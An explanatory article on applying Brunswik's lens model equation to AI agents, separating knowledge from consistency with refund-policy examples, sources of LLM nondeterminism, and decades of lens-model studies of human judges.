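# Separating what an AI agent knows from how consistently it applies it

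## Two ways to get a task wrong

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that completes tasks by taking a series of actions with tools such as databases, search engines and payment systems. An agent can fail because it misunderstands what a task requires, or because it understands the task but applies that understanding inconsistently from one case to the next. Psychologists have separated these two problems in human judges since the 1960s using the lens model equation, which splits a judge's accuracy into knowledge, consistency and the predictability of the task. In principle, researchers can do the same for AI agents, and the results can help people decide how far to trust an agent and how to check its work.

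OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists refund approval as a job that suits an agent, because it involves exceptions that fixed rules handle badly. Suppose a shop refunds anything returned within 30 days, and refunds goods that arrived broken at any time in the first year. Two agents each handle the same 100 requests, 20 of them from customers who report broken goods after day 30. The first agent doesn't know the rule about broken goods. It refuses every request made after day 30, so it gets those 20 wrong and the other 80 right. The second agent knows the whole policy, but on each request it has a one-in-five chance of misreading a date or skipping a check and making the wrong decision, so it also gets about 80 right.

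Both agents score 80%. An accuracy score counts errors and ignores where they fell, and where they fell is the whole difference here. If the shop puts the same 100 requests through both agents again, the first agent repeats every decision, including its 20 mistakes. The second makes about 20 mistakes again, but only about four of them hit the same customers as before, and it changes its decision on roughly 32 of the 100 requests. (These figures assume that its slips in one run have no bearing on its slips in the next.)

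The two agents also need different fixes. Adding one sentence about broken goods corrects the first agent but doesn't help the second, which already has the rule. For the second agent, the shop could run every request five times and take the majority decision, which would raise its accuracy to about 94%, again if the slips are independent. Running the first agent five times would produce the same wrong answer each time. The harm differs too. The first agent's mistakes all affect people who received broken goods. A customer whom the second agent wrongly refuses can ask again and will probably succeed, but a customer who is owed nothing can also keep asking until the agent makes a mistake in their favor.

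Real agents mix the two faults, and the shop isn't told which is which. One way to find out is to repeat the requests. Another is to compare the decisions with the facts of each case. In the first agent's log, every error involves broken goods and a late date, while the second agent's errors are scattered over requests of all kinds. Psychologists were comparing decisions with the facts of each case long before language models existed.

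### Brunswik's lens

Egon Brunswik, a psychologist who trained in Vienna and later taught at Berkeley, observed that people rarely have direct access to what they are judging. A doctor infers the severity of a disease from symptoms and test results, and a forecaster predicts tomorrow's weather from today's temperature and rainfall. Brunswik pictured the available information as a lens between a hidden state of the world and the person judging it. *Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) credits his colleague Fritz Heider with introducing the image, and Brunswik with an interest in experiment and measurement that Heider lacked.

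The picture has three parts. The *criterion* is the true value or correct outcome the judge is trying to determine. The *cues* are the information available at the time. The *judgment* is what the judge concludes from them. In the refund case, the criterion might be whether a vase was really broken when it arrived, and the cues might be the customer's photograph, the courier's delivery record and the number of claims the customer has made before. Each cue is fallible, since an honest customer may take a bad photograph and a vase may break after delivery.

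Brunswik drew the lens with two matching sides. One side shows how the cues relate to the criterion, which depends on the world, and the other shows how they relate to the judgments, which depends on the judge. If the cues are poor, even the best possible judge will sometimes be wrong. In a passage that Kaufmann and colleagues reproduce, Brunswik allowed that some errors come from "the organism as an imperfect machine" but considered the undependability of the cues the more fundamental source.

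Kenneth Hammond, who extended the idea from perception to professional judgment, gave an early demonstration in 1955. Ten clinical psychologists each estimated the IQ of 78 patients from four cues in the patients' responses to the Rorschach inkblot test. Scores on a standard IQ test were the criterion. Hammond used correlations and regressions, the tools on which the rest of the subject depends, to measure how closely each clinician's estimates followed the test scores, how strongly each cue was related to the scores, and how strongly each clinician relied on each cue.

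### Correlation and regression in plain words

A *correlation* is a number between −1 and +1 that measures how closely two sets of figures follow a straight-line relation. At +1 one rises in proportion to the other, at −1 one falls in proportion as the other rises, and at 0 there is no straight-line relation. In lens model research, *achievement* is the correlation between judgments and the criterion. The median achievement of Hammond's ten clinicians was 0.47. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one set of figures that its straight-line relation with the other accounts for, so 0.47 corresponds to about 22% of the variation in IQ scores.

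Achievement is the correlation between a judge's answers and the criterion, so a judge with a consistent bias can still get a perfect score. An agent that always paid customers exactly half of what they were owed would have an achievement of 1, because its payments would rise and fall in exact proportion to the right amounts.

*Linear regression* finds the formula that best predicts one quantity from several others by giving each a fixed weight and adding up the results. Since it is easiest to follow with amounts of money, suppose that the shop now asks an agent how much to pay for damaged goods. The agent has two cues, the price of the item and a damage score from 0 to 10, and the criterion is the loss that an inspector later finds. An analyst takes a few hundred of the agent's payments and fits a formula to them:

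payment = 0.4 × price + 3 × damage score

For a $100 item with a damage score of 5, the formula gives $55. If the agent paid $67, the $12 difference is the *residual*, the part of the judgment the formula doesn't explain. Consistently small residuals mean that the agent applies much the same weights every time. Large ones suggest that it doesn't, but they can also arise because the agent uses information the analyst didn't record, or uses a recorded cue nonlinearly.

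The analyst then fits the same kind of formula to the inspector's figures and gets 0.4 × price + 6 × damage score. Comparing the two formulas shows that the agent gives damage half the weight it should. This is a fault of knowledge, which would remain even if the agent followed its own formula exactly. The scatter of the agent's payments around its own formula is, with the caveats just given, a fault of execution. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) describes judgment and criterion as two functions of the same cues, with accuracy depending on how well the functions match. The lens model equation combines that match with the scatter around each formula.

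The judge in this procedure need not be human. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) uses the linear version to examine whether organisations and language models weight the same cues in the same direction and to the same degree. Researchers can only infer a human judge's use of cues from the judgments, but they can record a language model's internal states directly. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, therefore puts two lenses in series on the judge's side, one for how the model encodes the cues in an internal representation and one for how it reads an answer out of that representation. An error can enter at either stage. A regression on an agent's decisions recovers the rule that the decisions follow, which may be worse than the information inside the model would allow.

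### Why the same agent can act differently on the same input

Kaufmann and colleagues note that people given identical cues often give different judgments. It is less obvious why a computer program would do the same. The explanation begins with how an agent works. OpenAI describes an agent as a model, a set of tools and written instructions, which run together in a loop until the agent meets a stopping condition. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) follows one turn of the loop for an agent handling a refund dispute. The surrounding software combines the customer's goal, the conversation so far, the refund policy and the list of tools into one long text. The model writes a continuation, which the software interprets as an action, such as looking up the order. The software then carries out the action, adds the result to the record and starts the next turn.

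The model writes its continuation one *token* at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. A separate procedure then picks one. Often it picks by lottery, so that a token with a probability of 0.2 comes up in about a fifth of the draws. A setting called *temperature* controls how far the lottery favours the leading token. Hydari and Iqbal work through a toy example in which, for simplicity, each token stands for a whole action:

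| Action | Chance at temperature 0.5 | Chance at temperature 1 | Chance at temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order | 87% | 64% | 45% |
| Escalate to a human | 9% | 20% | 25% |
| Ask for details | 4% | 14% | 21% |
| Deny request | 0.1% | 2% | 8% |

The model's scores are the same in every column. At temperature 1, this agent would look up the order in about 64 runs out of 100 and deny the request outright in about two. Differences between runs then grow, because the model computes each token from the text so far, and each action changes what the agent sees next. An agent that has escalated the case may never read the order record. The second refund agent could behave this way, scoring the right action highest every time but occasionally sampling a different one.

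Setting the temperature to zero makes the procedure always choose the highest-scoring token instead of sampling at random. Outputs can still vary because computers round numbers, which makes the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. For example, a machine that keeps a limited number of digits gets 0 for (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ but 0.1 for 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰). When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny change in their scores can change which one is chosen.

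An experiment in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, shows the effect. The company sent a large open model the same request for information about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They then differed on Feynman's birthplace, with 992 giving "Queens, New York" and eight giving "New York City". That difference is harmless, but others affect whether the answer is right. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models without random sampling on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. For one seven-billion-parameter model trained to reason at length before answering, accuracy on the AIME'24 mathematics contest had a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of about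 nine percentage points. The contest has only 30 problems, so each changed answer moves the score by more than three points. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's spread was about one point.

Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order of additions to the way a chip schedules its parallel threads. Thinking Machines agrees that rounding plays a part but rejects the scheduling explanation, since the same multiplication repeated on the same chip gives exactly the same result each time. It attributes the changing order to batch size instead. A server groups requests from many users, and the size of the group, which depends on how busy the server is, affects the order of the arithmetic. In support of this explanation, when Thinking Machines rewrote the routines so that batch size no longer affected that order, all 1,000 answers came out identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller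 model, the better version of the fix took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26.

Rounding affects mid-range token probabilities most. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured how token probabilities varied across several chips and models, and found the variation negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. Users of some recent models also cannot set the temperature to zero. According to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the temperature setting. According to the documentation for LiteLLM, a similar software layer, Claude Fable 5.1 rejects any value except the default.

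An agent can be perfectly repeatable and still be inconsistent. Suppose the refund shop's engineers remove every source of chance, so that a given email always gets the same decision. The agent may still refund one customer and refuse another with the same facts because one email was curt and the other apologetic. Running each email twice would not reveal this problem, but a regression of the decisions on the facts would, because the effect of tone would appear as scatter that the policy cannot explain. *Repeatability*, the agreement between runs on the same input, therefore needs to be measured separately from *consistency*, which is how steadily a judge applies its own rule across cases.

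### The question of scale

AI companies have improved their models largely by *scaling*, which means making models larger or training them with more computing power. Scaling could fix the first refund agent, since a more capable model is less likely to overlook half of a policy. The effect on the second agent is harder to predict. When a model puts more probability on the right action, an unlucky draw or a rounding error is less likely to make it choose a wrong one. But people give more capable agents longer and messier tasks, with more close decisions and more steps where they can make a mistake.

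One hypothesis is that scaling improves an agent's knowledge while its execution stays uneven. If so, familiar ways of checking an agent would be misleading. The second agent would pass any written exam on the refund policy and still mishandle a fifth of its customers, and a supervisor who asked it to explain the rules would be reassured. Overseers would then have to decide what to test instead, and which decisions to leave to an agent. No study appears to have reported every term of the lens model equation for AI agents across a range of model sizes, so for now the hypothesis has to be tested with related measures, each of which captures only part of what the equation separates.

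## The lens model equation, term by term

In 1964, three papers in *Psychological Review* expressed Brunswik's lens model as equations. The first was by Hursch, Hammond and Hursch, and the second by Hammond, Hursch and Todd. The third was a three-page note by Ledyard Tucker, whose version became standard. Kaufmann (2009), in *Flesh on the bones*, credits Tucker with simplifying the earlier formula by adding a single term for how well the judge's policy matches the task. One aim of the work was to compare judges who face different tasks. An achievement of 0.5 is close to the best possible if the cues allow no more than 0.55, but poor if they allow 0.95.

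Tucker's version reads

r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1 − R_e²)·√(1 − R_s²)

where r_a is achievement. The other four letters are also correlations, and all of them come out of two regressions.

### Two regressions on the same cues

Take the shop's damage claims again. Call the inspector's figure Y_e (e for environment) and the agent's payment Y_s (s for subject, the psychologists' word for the person in an experiment). The analyst fits one regression to each, with price and damage score as the cues and the same claims both times. Each figure then splits into the formula's prediction, P, and a residual, E:

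Y_e = P_e + E_e

Y_s = P_s + E_s

R_e is the correlation between the inspector's figures and the formula's predictions of them. It measures *environmental predictability*, or how well a weighted sum of these cues can predict the truth. R_s is the same correlation for the judge's payments, and psychologists interpret it as the judge's *consistency*. The square of each is the share of variance that the formula accounts for. So if σ_s is the standard deviation of the payments, the predicted payments have a standard deviation of R_s·σ_s and the residuals have one of √(1 − R_s²)·σ_s. The same relationships hold for the inspector's figures.

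The next step uses *covariance*, the average product of two quantities' deviations from their means. (Dividing a covariance by both standard deviations gives the correlation.) Covariances of sums add up piece by piece, so

cov(Y_e, Y_s) = cov(P_e, P_s) + cov(P_e, E_s) + cov(E_e, P_s) + cov(E_e, E_s)

The two middle terms are zero because the regression weights minimize the sum of the squared residuals. If the agent's residuals still tended to rise with price, a slightly larger weight on price would reduce that sum, so the weights would not be the best ones. The residuals therefore have no correlation with any cue, or with any weighted sum of the cues. The inspector's predictions, P_e, are a weighted sum of the same cues, so they have no correlation with the agent's residuals. The other middle term is zero by the same argument.

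This works only if both regressions use the same cues and the same cases. The cross terms may not vanish if an analyst adds a cue only to the inspector's formula, or fits the formulas to last month's claims and applies them to this month's.

Two terms remain. Let G be the correlation between the two sets of predictions and C the correlation between the two sets of residuals. Then

cov(P_e, P_s) = G × R_e·σ_e × R_s·σ_s

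cov(E_e, E_s) = C × √(1 − R_e²)·σ_e × √(1 − R_s²)·σ_s

Adding these and dividing by σ_e·σ_s gives the equation. G is *matching*, the equation's measure of knowledge, and C is *residual agreement*.

The equation is an identity, so it holds however the judge thinks, provided that both the judgments and the outcomes vary. A very small batch of numbers is enough to check it. The University of Pennsylvania's *Guessing means* lists two marks, M and P, for six students, along with a third mark to predict and a judge's guesses at it. The best formula for the third mark is 0.71 × M + 0.33 × P − 2.3, and the best formula for the guesses is 0.50 × M + 0.49 × P + 0.76. These figures give R_e = 0.996, R_s = 0.998, G = 0.98 and C = −0.55. The first term is 0.978 and the second is −0.003. Their sum, 0.975, matches the correlation calculated directly between the guesses and the third mark. The large negative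 C means very little here, because it is a chance correlation between errors of one or two marks across six students.

### Two judges with the same score

Suppose two judges work on a task with R_e = 0.8, and their residuals are uncorrelated with the task's residuals, so C = 0. The second term is then zero, and achievement is the product of G, R_e and R_s.

| | Matching (G) | Consistency (R_s) | Achievement | If consistency were perfect | If matching were perfect |
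|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.456 | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| Judge B | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.456 | 0.48 | 0.76 |

Judge A has nearly the right policy but applies it erratically, while Judge B applies a poor policy steadily. As with the two refund agents, you can't tell from the score that training in the rules would help B a great deal and A almost not at all. The column for perfect consistency is G·R_e, which is what each judge's formula would achieve if it made the decisions instead of the judge.

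The damage-claims agent gave the damage score a weight of 3, where the inspector's formula had 6. With standard deviations of $25 for prices and 2.5 points for damage scores, and no correlation between the two, that agent's G is 0.94, about the same as Judge A's. Halving the weight of the more important cue lowers G only slightly because the payments still rise with price and damage, though in the wrong proportion. An agent that paid by price alone would have a G of 0.55, a little below Judge B's.

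Because the terms multiply, improving the weaker one raises achievement more than improving the stronger one by the same amount. Raising Judge A's consistency by 0.05 adds 0.038 to achievement, while raising A's matching by 0.05 adds 0.024. Neither judge's achievement can exceed 0.8 unless the judge uses information in the cases that the task formula leaves out.

The same algebra applies when a second judge replaces the criterion. Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021), in *"Noise" and Social Judgment Theory*, give agreement between two people as roughly G times the product of their consistencies. Two people with the same policy, each with Judge A's consistency of 0.60, would produce judgments that correlate at only 0.36, and an onlooker could easily conclude that they disagreed about the rules.

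### When the second term matters

Doherty and colleagues leave the second term out of their version because it is usually small. Its size depends on how badly the two formulas fit. For Judge A, the two square roots multiply to 0.48, so a residual agreement (C) of 0.25 would add 0.12 to achievement. For Judge B, they multiply to 0.19, so the same C would add about 0.05.

Karelaia and Hogarth note that C may differ from zero if the analyst omitted a variable or the judge used a cue nonlinearly. An agent that looked at the customer's photograph and paid more when the crack ran through the base would have positive residuals on the same claims where the inspector's figures were also higher than the formula's predictions. C would be positive, and the agent would deserve credit for it. The accuracy of a judge with enough of this kind of knowledge can even exceed R_e.

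In some real cases, the second term accounts for most of a judge's achievement. Kaufmann reprints the figures for six judges in a 1981 study of lie detection by Szucko and Kleinmuntz, in which R_e was 0.52. The most accurate judge had an achievement of 0.43, with G = 0.58, R_s = 0.49 and C = 0.37. With these values, the first term contributes about 0.15 and the second about 0.28, or roughly two-thirds of the judge's achievement. Another judge had the highest G of the six, 0.76, but an achievement of only 0.08, because that judge's consistency (R_s) was 0.37 and C was slightly negative.

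### What R_s mixes together

R_s has the most misleading name of the four terms. It measures how well a formula fits the agent's judgments, and the fit can be poor even when the agent is consistent.

Much of the literature still treats R_s as a measure of steadiness. Kaufmann describes it as the similarity of a teacher's repeated estimates. Doherty and colleagues say that 1 − R_s² can estimate *occasion noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's term in *Noise* for variation in one person's judgments of the same case on different occasions. Both readings are right if the regression captures the judge's whole policy. If the analyst left part of the policy out, both wrongly attribute the resulting drop in R_s to the judge's inconsistency.

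Suppose a judge could assess each case an unlimited number of times with no memory of earlier attempts. The average of those judgments is the judge's policy for that case. The policy has a linear part, which a weighted sum of the cues reproduces, and a systematic remainder. Each single judgment is the policy plus some noise. These three parts are uncorrelated, so their shares of the variance in judgments add up to 1, and R_s² is only the linear part's share.

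A judge whose shares are 0.5 linear, 0.3 systematic remainder and 0.2 noise has an R_s of √0.5, or 0.71. A second judge, with shares of 0.5 linear, 0.5 systematic remainder and no noise, has the same R_s but is perfectly repeatable.

The refund policy has exactly this trouble in it. Suppose that the 100 requests consist of 40 that are on time with the goods intact, 20 on time and broken, 20 late and intact, and 20 late and broken. The analyst records two cues, whether the request is late and whether the goods arrived broken, and fits a weighted sum. A weighted sum has to give breakage the same effect before and after day 30, but under the policy breakage matters only after day 30. The best formula for the correct decisions therefore has an R_e of 0.80, even though the policy leaves nothing to chance. The table gives the values for the two agents from the first section and for a third that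 never makes a mistake. (For the agent that slips, they are the values that a very large batch with the same mix would give.)

| Agent | Achievement | G | R_s | C | Correlation between two runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Doesn't know the rule about broken goods | 0.61 | 0.76 | 1.00 | no residuals | 1.00 |
| Knows the policy, slips one time in five | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.26 |

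The agent that lacks half the policy scores as perfectly consistent and the flawless agent does not, because a weighted sum can reproduce the flawed rule, "refuse anything late", but not the true policy. Using R_s to rank these agents by reliability would therefore put the flawed agent first.

In this case, the analyst can easily fix the problem by adding a third cue that equals 1 only when a request is both late and broken. R_e then rises to 1, as does the flawless agent's R_s. The ignorant agent has G = 0.61 and R_s = 1, and the careless one has G = 1 and R_s = 0.51, so the equation separates knowledge from consistency as intended. The derivation still holds as long as both formulas contain the same terms, because regression residuals are uncorrelated with every term in the formula, including products and squares. But the analyst has to know which term to add, which may be difficult when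 the policy is more complicated than the shop's.

### Separating noise from a missed policy

Repeating the cases avoids this problem. When a judge goes through the same cases twice, the linear part and the systematic remainder of the judgments stay the same, and only the noise changes. If the noise in the two passes is independent, the correlation between the passes equals the share of variance that isn't noise. It is 0.8 for the judge with shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and 1 for the judge with no noise.

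Subtracting R_s² from the correlation between passes leaves a systematic remainder of 0.3 (0.8 − 0.5) for the first judge and 0.5 (1 − 0.5) for the second. R_s is squared because the correlation between passes is already a share of variance. Comparing that correlation with unsquared R_s, 0.80 against 0.71 for the first judge, would make the missed policy look trivial.

The lens model equation gives the same answer if we use the second pass as the criterion. Both passes follow the same formula, so G is 1 and the first term is 0.71 × 0.71, or 0.5. The second term is C × 0.5. For the total to reach 0.8, C must be 0.6, so 60% of what the regression left unexplained was policy. For the noiseless judge, C is 1, so all of the unexplained part was policy.

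*Effects of Stress on Judgment and Decision Making In Dynamic Tasks* (Hammond and Lusk, 1991) reprints an experiment by Thomas Stewart and colleagues that included the necessary repeats. Seven research meteorologists estimated the chance of hail within 30 minutes for 75 radar scans of storms, each described by the same six cues. They then judged 25 of the scans again in a new order, and none of them reported noticing. For hail of any kind, the correlations between the first and second forecasts ran from 0.89 to 0.95, so noise made up between 5% and 11% of the variance. For severe hail, six of the seven correlations were 0.92 or higher and the other was 0.69. With only 25 repeats, a few scans were enough to produce that low figure. The meteorologist had put one of them at 10% the first time and 50% the second, and without that scan the correlation would have been 0.82.

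An analyst can shrink the systematic remainder by adding nonlinear terms to the regression. In the same experiment, Stewart and colleagues added the squares of three cues because plots suggested that most of the meteorologists raised their forecasts increasingly fast as the radar readings climbed. The regression then treated this curve as part of the policy, whereas a purely linear formula would have counted it as inconsistency.

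Few researchers have asked judges to assess the same scenarios more than once. Of the 31 studies in Kaufmann's meta-analysis, only three reported how reliable the judgments were. One of those three repeated 20 of its 100 scenarios, and the correlation between a judge's repeated judgments ranged from 0.20 for one judge to 0.99 for another. For most studies of human judges, we can't tell from the published numbers whether a low R_s reflects an erratic judge or a formula that was too simple.

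An analyst can use repeated judgments to measure how much of a judge's policy the regression missed, but needs C to tell whether the missed part was any good. Calculating C means going back to the ordinary equation, which includes the true criterion. The agent that refunds apologetic customers and refuses curt ones is perfectly repeatable, so the effect of tone is part of the systematic remainder, along with any real insight the agent has. Tone has no bearing on whether a vase was broken, so it adds nothing to C. A large remainder with C near zero suggests that the agent is consistently responding to something irrelevant.

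A judge may also be unsteady in acquiring information or in processing it. Stewart and Lusk (1994), in *7 Components of Judgmental Forecasting Skill*, separate the reliability of the two. A refund agent might misread a date, which is an error in acquisition, or read it correctly and skip a check, which is an error in processing. R_s reflects both errors if the analyst records the true date, but only the processing error if the analyst records the date the agent believed it saw. Two studies of microbursts, sudden downdrafts that endanger aircraft, suggest how unreliable acquisition can be. In Hammond and Lusk's summary, forecasters agreed modestly when the researchers gave them exact cue values. They agreed less when they had to read the cues from changing storm displays themselves, and their readings of the cue they considered most important had almost nothing in common.

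### Constant errors that correlation ignores

You could not identify the agent that always pays half of what it owes from any term in the lens model equation, because G, R_s and C, like achievement, do not depend on the level or spread of the judgments.

Stewart and Lusk add two terms to deal with this, building on a decomposition by the meteorologist Allan Murphy. Murphy's starting point is a *skill score*, which compares a judge's mean squared error with the error of someone who gives the average outcome for every case. Perfect judgments score 1, judgments no better than the average score 0, and worse ones score below 0. If s_j and s_c are the standard deviations of the judgments and the criterion, then

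skill = r_a² − (r_a − s_j/s_c)² − ((mean judgment − mean criterion)/s_c)²

The first subtraction is *conditional bias*, a penalty for judgments that spread too widely or too narrowly given how accurate they are. The second is *unconditional bias*, a penalty for judgments that are too high or too low on average. Suppose the true losses average $60 with a standard deviation of $20. The agent that pays half loses 0.25 for conditional bias and 2.25 for unconditional bias. Its skill falls from 1 to −1.5, so the shop would do better to pay every customer $60 without looking at the claim.

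Two of the hail forecasters provide a less artificial example. They were about equally good at telling hailstorms from other storms, with correlations of 0.48 and 0.45 between forecast and outcome, but the first had a skill score of 0.05 and the second had −0.88. Almost all of the difference came from unconditional bias. Hail followed about 15% of the scans, and the size of the second forecaster's penalty for this bias implies an average forecast of about 51%. Both kinds of bias lowered the scores of all seven forecasters, and four of them had negative skill scores for hail of any kind.

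Murphy called the squared correlation a measure of *potential skill*, since anyone who knows a forecaster's bias can correct for it. That is reasonable for a weather forecaster whose numbers pass through an editor, but less so for an agent that sends out payments itself, with no one correcting them first. It is also unclear whether a constant error should count as a failure of knowledge or of execution. An agent might have learned the wrong scale, or it might know the right amount and lower it every time, and the bias terms would be identical.

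### Correlated cues and small samples

Cues tend to be correlated. Expensive items may also be fragile, for example, so that price and damage rise together. This makes it hard to tell from a regression which cue the judge was following. When two cues have a correlation of 0.9, the margin of error on each weight is about 2.3 times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. Kaufmann and colleagues add that if a judge combines cues other than by adding them up, it may be impossible to assess the importance of any single cue.

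When cues are correlated, G and R_s are more reliable than the weights, because they depend only on the predictions, and quite different weights can produce nearly the same predictions. But this also makes G less sensitive to wrong weights. The agent that halved the weight on damage had a G of 0.94 when price and damage were unrelated. If they correlate at 0.5, its G rises to 0.98 even though the agent hasn't changed. Its mistake will matter more if the shop starts to sell cheap things that break.

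Small samples do more harm, because a regression with enough cues will fit patterns in pure chance. When judgments are unrelated to the cues, the expected value of R_s² is the number of cues divided by one less than the number of cases. Doherty and colleagues describe a study in which 16 insurance managers each judged 200 job candidates from 66 cues. A manager who ignored the files and picked ratings at random would have had an R_s of about 0.58 in a regression on all 66 cues. The researchers therefore tested their formulas on cases they had left out of the fitting, and the managers' R_s values there ranged from 0.45 to 0.70. Kaufmann instead used a statistical adjustment, which lowered the average R_s in the meta-analysis from 0.77 to 0.72.

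Inflating R_s also distorts G. The equation must balance in every sample, so when chance raises R_e and R_s, another term must fall. That term is usually G, because the two formulas have each fitted different noise. Suppose an analyst studied Judge A with six cues and only 30 cases. On average, the regressions would give a consistency of about 0.70 when the true value is 0.60, and a matching of about 0.77 when the true value is 0.95. Judge A's real fault is erratic execution, but the analyst would attribute much of the poor performance to a lack of knowledge.

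## What the equation showed about human judges

In 1972, Kenneth Hammond and D. A. Summers argued in *Cognitive Control*, an article in *Psychological Review*, that acquiring knowledge and controlling its use are different processes. They used G to measure the first and R_s to measure the second. In their terms, the refund agent that made mistakes on one request in five had the knowledge but lacked control over its use.

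Part of their evidence came from an experiment they had run with Deane, in which they told people the rule that connected the cues with the criterion, so nobody had to discover it. Achievement was 0.84 on a task with a linear rule but only 0.58 on a task with a nonlinear rule. G was similar in both, so poorer understanding of the nonlinear rule is unlikely to explain the difference. If the two tasks were equally predictable and the second term of the equation was negligible, people must have been about 70% as consistent on the nonlinear task as on the linear one.

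Hammond and Summers also reanalysed data from the Swedish psychologist Berndt Brehmer. In two sets of judgments, knowledge (G) was nearly perfect, at 0.98 and 0.99, but consistency (R_s) was 0.78 and 0.90. At the lower pair of values, perfect consistency would have raised achievement by more than a quarter, and perfect knowledge by only 2%. As with the hail forecasts, this interpretation holds for a nonlinear task only if the judge's formula includes the curve.

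### The trouble with outcome feedback

Hammond and Summers blamed outcome feedback, which means telling people the right answer after each judgment. In a task that isn't perfectly predictable, even the best rule is sometimes wrong. Suppose a claims assessor already knows the inspector's formula, 0.4 × price + 6 × damage score, and pays $70 for a $100 item with a damage score of 5. The inspector then finds a loss of $85 because of a crack that neither cue reflects. The assessor can't tell from one outcome whether the rule was wrong or the case was unusual. If the assessor responds by paying a little more on the next claim, that payment departs from the best rule, and the next surprise will prompt another adjustment. The weights may stay right on average, so G remains high, but the payments scatter around the amounts the formula gives, and R_s falls.

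If this is correct, people should learn more from information about the cues than from outcomes. F. J. Todd and Hammond had tested this in 1965, in an experiment described in Holzworth's *Annotated Bibliography of Cue Probability Learning Studies* (1999). Seventy-two undergraduates estimated the number on the back of each card from the size of a circle on the front and the positions of a chord and a pointer in it. One group saw the number after each card. A second group received information that let them compare how much they relied on each cue with how well it predicted the number, and a third group got both. The comparison helped more than the outcomes did, and students who got both did no better than those who got the comparison alone.

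Some people do fairly well with outcome feedback. Holzworth also summarizes an experiment by Peterson, Hammond and Summers in which 57 people judged 200 cases from three cues. Their achievement was about 0.73, when the best possible was 0.83. R_s was about 0.90, and their answers correlated at about 0.85 with those of the ideal formula. This correlation equals G × R_s, so G was about 0.94. They lost some accuracy to imperfect knowledge and rather more to inconsistency, but neither loss was large.

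### A simulated naval command

All these tasks presented a fixed series of cases. In *Modeling and analysis of a dynamic judgment task using a Lens Model*, Bisantz, Kirlik and colleagues (2000) studied a task closer to the work of an AI agent. Participants acted as an anti-air warfare coordinator in a laboratory simulation of a ship's combat information center. The situation changed as they worked, so no single formula could describe the environment for everyone. The researchers therefore built a separate environmental model for each participant and let it vary over time.

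The participants had similar policies. Bisantz and colleagues concluded that performance differed because of how well people executed their strategies rather than what they knew about the task, and they recommended adding practice in consistent execution to the usual training. In a later chapter on the simulation, *Knowledge versus Execution in Dynamic Judgment Tasks* (2012), they more cautiously attributed the gap between high and low performers partly to consistency and partly to knowledge. The simulation is therefore good evidence that execution matters in a changing environment, but weaker evidence that it matters more than knowledge.

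### Averages from five decades of studies

To find out what is typical, Karelaia and Hogarth collected lens model results from 78 papers written between 1954 and 2006. The papers covered 259 task environments, with an average of 19 judges in each and 88 judgments per judge, and almost 320,000 judgments in all. Karelaia and Hogarth left out studies with no model of the environment and studies that analysed the pooled judgments of a group. They treated each environment's averages as one observation.

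| Term | Mean | Median | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement (r_a) | 0.55 | 0.57 | −0.06 | 1.00 |
| Matching (G) | 0.81 | 0.91 | −0.01 | 1.00 |
| Consistency (R_s) | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| Environmental predictability (R_e) | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Residual agreement (C) | 0.05 | 0.00 | −0.11 | 1.00 |

Imperfect knowledge and imperfect consistency reduced people's accuracy by about the same amount going by the means, but inconsistency reduced it more going by the medians, because a minority of environments with very poor matching pull down the mean of G. The mean of C is less certain than the others, since many experimental papers didn't report it and Karelaia and Hogarth assumed it was zero in those cases. They also found that G·R_e averaged 0.64, so a formula fitted to the judge's judgments would usually have been more accurate than the judge, as Goldberg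 had found with clinicians.

These figures come from a 2007 working paper. For the final article, published in *Psychological Bulletin* in 2008, Karelaia and Hogarth changed the sample to 249 environments from 86 papers. They summarized the revision in the 2007 newsletter of the Brunswik Society, an association of lens model researchers. The broad findings stayed the same. They wrote that linear models captured around 80% of the variance in both outcomes and judgments. This must refer to correlations of about 0.80, which correspond to 64% of the variance.

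In the working paper, judges were more consistent in more predictable environments, but only in field studies, where the correlation between predictability (R_e) and consistency (R_s) was 0.52. In the revised version, the relationship appeared in laboratory studies but not in field studies. The sample changed only modestly between the two versions, so this result is too unstable to build on.

### Correcting for measurement error

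Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, argued that averages like these are too low because they ignore measurement error. They analysed 49 tasks from 31 studies and excluded any study that gave judges feedback, reasoning that doctors and managers seldom learn how their judgments turned out. An unreliable measure lowers every correlation that involves it, and the standard correction is to divide the correlation by the square root of the measure's reliability. If a study of medical judgment didn't report a reliability, they used 0.73, which would turn an R_s of 0.81 into about 0.95.

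| Term | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Achievement (r_a) | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Matching (G) | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Consistency (R_s) | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Environmental predictability (R_e) | 0.73 | 0.81 |

The correction removes the effect of unreliable judgment, which R_s is supposed to detect, so the higher R_s doesn't mean that people are more consistent than earlier researchers thought. The corrected value measures how well a linear formula fits the judge's stable policy, which is useful to know but is a different quantity from the original R_s. For the judge in the earlier example whose judgments were 20% noise, dividing by the square root of 0.8 raises R_s from 0.71 to 0.79.

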